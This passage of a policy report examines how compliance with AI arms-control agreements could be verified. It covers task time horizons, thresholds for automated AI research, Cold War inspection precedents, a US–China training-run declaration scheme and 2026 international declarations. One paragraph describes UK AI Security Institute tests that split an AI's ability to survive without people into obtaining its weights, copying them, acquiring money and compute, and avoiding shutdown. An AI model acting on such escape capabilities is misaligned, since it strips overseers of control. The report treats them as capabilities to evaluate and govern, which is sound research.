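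All three approaches work better for investigating an accusation than for routine inspection. They are also better at exposing a state that claims human control and has no records than at exposing one that keeps careful false records. A rule that treated a missing record as a violation would at least give armies a reason to keep records. But it would also require governments to hand over details of real attacks during a war, which few would accept.

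### Task length as a measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, based on how long tasks take people, and so is not a scale of agents' autonomy, though it can look like one. It doesn't measure how long an agent works alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

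In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier figure doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the figure grows tenfold in a year, and a developer whose best model now manages 40 hours would reach a treaty threshold of 170 hours, roughly a working month, in seven or eight months.

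Growth that fast makes measurement errors less serious than they look. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, amounts to a little over four months of progress. A regulator using the threshold to decide which models to study could tolerate being four months early or late, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would not accept an error of that size.

The threshold would also have to specify a success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of eight hours. If its success curve keeps the same shape, the model reaches 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a company's accounts needs the 99% rate, while someone using it to look for flaws in software may be content with 50%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of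 them very short.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A company running 100,000 agents on one-hour jobs could get an enormous amount of work done without supervision, even if the model's time horizon is modest.

Time horizon can therefore serve as a capability threshold but not as a test of autonomy. A regulator can use it to estimate how much a model could do if left to work alone. The estimate depends on the tasks used, which come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Naam notes that OpenAI's own figure for its internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. A treaty would have to specify the tasks as well as the number of hours, and provide for replacing the tasks once models had mastered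 them.

### Research without people

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that AI caused the speed-up rather than extra computing or other inputs.

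METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra concludes from this that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She may well be right, since the rule requires only a plausible link to AI. But an inspector could not prove a violation with a range that starts at 1.3.

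The threshold also describes a company rather than a model, because the same weights would speed up research much less at a firm with few chips and no experienced researchers. An inspector could not take away a copy of the model and test it for this property, but would have to examine the company's research output, its computing records and its staff's accounts of who did what.

The ability to survive without people is easier to break into parts. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published tests that divide it into obtaining model weights, copying them to new machines, acquiring money and computing, and avoiding shutdown. Testers can observe whether a model succeeds at each. The result still depends partly on the outside world, because a model that can rent a server from a careless company may be unable to rent one from a company that checks its customers' identities.

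### Why a chemist's intent is easier to check

A chemical company's intentions, like an operator's attention, can't be observed directly. Inspectors can still learn something about a company's intentions, because anyone who means to make nerve agent has to buy precursors, run reactors and protect the workers. They can also ask whether the quantities of chemicals fit the declared purpose.

The closest equivalent for weapons would be to compare an army's munitions with its operators and control stations. An army with 10,000 loitering munitions and 20 trained operators would have to explain how a person could approve each attack. It could answer that the operators would launch only 50 a day between them, so the stock would last 200 days. The mismatch would be suspicious only if inspectors knew that the army planned to launch thousands at once.

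Converting a chemical plant also takes time and leaves residues in the pipes, whereas switching a munition to automatic takes seconds and may leave only an entry in the owner's log. Governments could still list the weapons that have an automatic mode and declare how many they own, much as they declare chemicals. Inspectors could check that count against the weapons in a depot, but not how often crews had used the mode.

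## What states would have to reveal to be inspected

An army that lets inspectors count the munitions in a depot also shows them where the depot is, how many guards it has and what else the army keeps there, all of which an enemy could use in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit weapons. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

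Inspection must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter it, while revealing so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If even the least inspection that deters cheating reveals too much, there can be no agreement, although both governments would be better off with one.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much inspection the first requirement takes. Suppose a government that arms in secret has a chance *λ* of finishing its weapon each year, pays *k* a year for trying, and would gain *G* from success. The agreement gives it a reward *S*, such as trade, which it loses if inspectors catch it (with probability *τ*) or if it finishes the weapon and reveals it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

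(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

If *λ* is 10%, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 30, inspectors need a 22% chance of catching the cheat each year. If the weapon becomes quicker to build and *λ* rises to 20%, they need a 54% chance. Any improvement in AI training methods that shortens a secret project would have the same effect.

The second requirement depends on what else inspectors would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the work. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors in factories and depots. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed stocks of war material so low that France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise of protection.

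Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed inspections even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

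The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect each other's missile production. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them themselves. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

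### Where AI falls among other technologies

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to predict which technologies are hard to inspect without revealing too much. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors might learn. They examined 24 technologies and found the worst prospects for agreement in what they call the "dead zone", where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and both are widespread.

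Their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so it has no entry for data centres or model weights. The last two rows of the table apply their criteria to both.

| | Telling military from civilian use | Role in armed forces | Role in the economy | What close inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Hard: the same plants can serve both | A few specialist units | Very wide | Mostly trade secrets |
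| Biology | Very hard: the agents are microscopic and the equipment is ordinary | A few specialist units | Very wide | Trade secrets and biodefence work |
| Data centres | Easy to find, but military and civilian jobs look alike | Wide and growing | Very wide | Research schedules, and military or intelligence work on the same chips |
| Model weights | Very hard: one file can serve a hospital and an army | Wide and growing | Very wide | The model itself |

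A paint factory contains few military secrets, which helps chemical inspectors. Its owner mainly wants to protect recipes, and managed access can usually do that. A state would have much more to hide in a data centre that runs intelligence analysis alongside commercial work.

The two variables explain the difference between chemistry and biology less well. Vaynman and Volpe say that both kinds of weapon belong to specialist units and that both industries are ubiquitous, yet they class chemistry as niche and put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. Microbes can multiply, which makes limits on stocks nearly meaningless, and this probably explains more of the difference.

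Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because inspectors would have to study a system's inner workings to learn its purpose. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, though governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

If an agreement covered every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian training, though they could still learn secrets while measuring it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked compliance, but the ban would have burdened civilians far too heavily. A duty to declare large training runs would burden them much less.

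### A US–China duty to declare training runs

Daley works through an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on the chips the agreement covers. Undeclared runs above that amount would be forbidden. Laboratories, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both governments could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

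Even simple records could reveal a lot. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips reports the share in use each week. That share is 60% for months, rises to 95% for eight weeks and then falls back. A rival can infer that an extra 35,000 chips worked for 56 days, which at a typical speed is about 7×10^25 FLOP. The inspectors only wanted to know whether a run had passed 10^26 FLOP, but the rival has learned the approximate size of a new model and when its training ended.

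Daley's main claim is that better monitoring can make this worse. Software that finds forbidden runs in the records can also combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to work out a laboratory's plans. A government also has to consider what future software might find in records it hands over today. If the government shares less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first government's fear of spying.

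Measurement cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

Daley wants the monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. Lawfare argues that software could help, because programmers can write code that keeps and sends only what the check requires, whereas people remember what they see. Both sides can also read the code beforehand. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with private data from several organisations. *AI Verification is needed for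 the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the engineering firm behind Amodo is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot is meant to let developers prove narrow claims, such as that certain chips are running models and not training them, while keeping the weights and data hidden.

Better technology can reduce disclosure, as the missile sensor did, so Daley's spiral is not inevitable. But that sensor only had to recognise a missile as it left a factory, whereas an AI monitor would produce answers for years that a rival could piece together. The site could reveal less by reporting yearly instead of weekly, but its 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, so a yearly report might arrive long after the model was trained and copied.

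### Who has done the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and his colleagues at Uppsala University examined 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other. International institutions provide the inspectors for 4.9% of the mechanisms in two-state treaties, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more members. The pattern is clear, but the numbers are small, since these percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38.

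Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send data continuously, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This may largely reflect the practices of a few big agencies, including the one that checks nuclear sites. The study also found ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and other means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest including similar protection in an AI treaty with many members, which would be new.

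Staffing could be a serious problem. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn an estimated $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced staff. An AI agency could hire ordinary technicians to count chips and check seals, but it would need people with rare skills to search a model for dangerous abilities.

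### An agency, an exchange or national auditors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new agency, modelled on the OPCW, that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services, and visit sites where something looks odd. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. The need for an accusation has kept challenge inspections unused. Their best argument for an agency is that states cannot easily dismiss its findings as a rival's propaganda. An agency would also be simpler than having every member inspect every other, which would involve 18,528 pairs among 193 states.

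The main objection is that an inspection agency can be a cover for spies, as it was in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman accept that a trusted third party would in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes a partial remedy, which is to use experts from countries such as Australia that have no frontier laboratories to favour and no programme that could use stolen methods. It concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. An inspector from any country could also be bribed.

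*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) proposes starting with an exchange among verification experts. Panda and McKeon, both nuclear specialists, point out that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they want technical work to begin even if an agreement seems unlikely. American and Soviet scientists held joint verification experiments during the Cold War, starting at the Nevada test site. A similar exchange between American and Chinese experts could test sensors on harmless jobs without opening a working laboratory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reply that bilateral exchanges will not be enough for a technology spread around the world. Exchanges can also be slow. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades preparing the methods later used to monitor the nuclear test ban.

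Leaving inspections to each country's own auditors would reveal the least to other countries. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules on developing and deploying frontier AI can allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. If national auditors sent only their findings abroad, governments could build on existing laws such as the EU's AI Act. But a rival government would have to trust auditors who might protect their own country's companies. Chemical declarations also come from national authorities, and Syria's shows why outsiders need to check them. National audits seem a good first layer, but they could not reassure governments that deeply distrust each other.

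Lewis thinks the discussion is premature. In his view, an agreement needs few participants, a shared sense of danger, and a shared belief that governments must act on it. He sees little sign that China or Russia wants serious talks with the United States, and expects that China might join negotiations mainly to slow American progress. He writes that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could have the same effect if one country trained its models with much less compute than the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

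Lewis is probably right about the current politics, but politics can change faster than engineers can build a monitoring system. Soviet leaders rejected missile inspections in the early 1980s but accepted them by 1987, after concluding that their generals' secrecy mostly hid incompetence. Governments that don't test monitoring equipment before a crisis will have little ready to offer during one.

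### What governments had endorsed by December 2026

On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The same month, President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

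The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, though first reports named six. It also lists companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to develop common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign and that the declaration sets no shared risk limits.

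Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, by November 2027, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither his request nor the Paris Call gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre.
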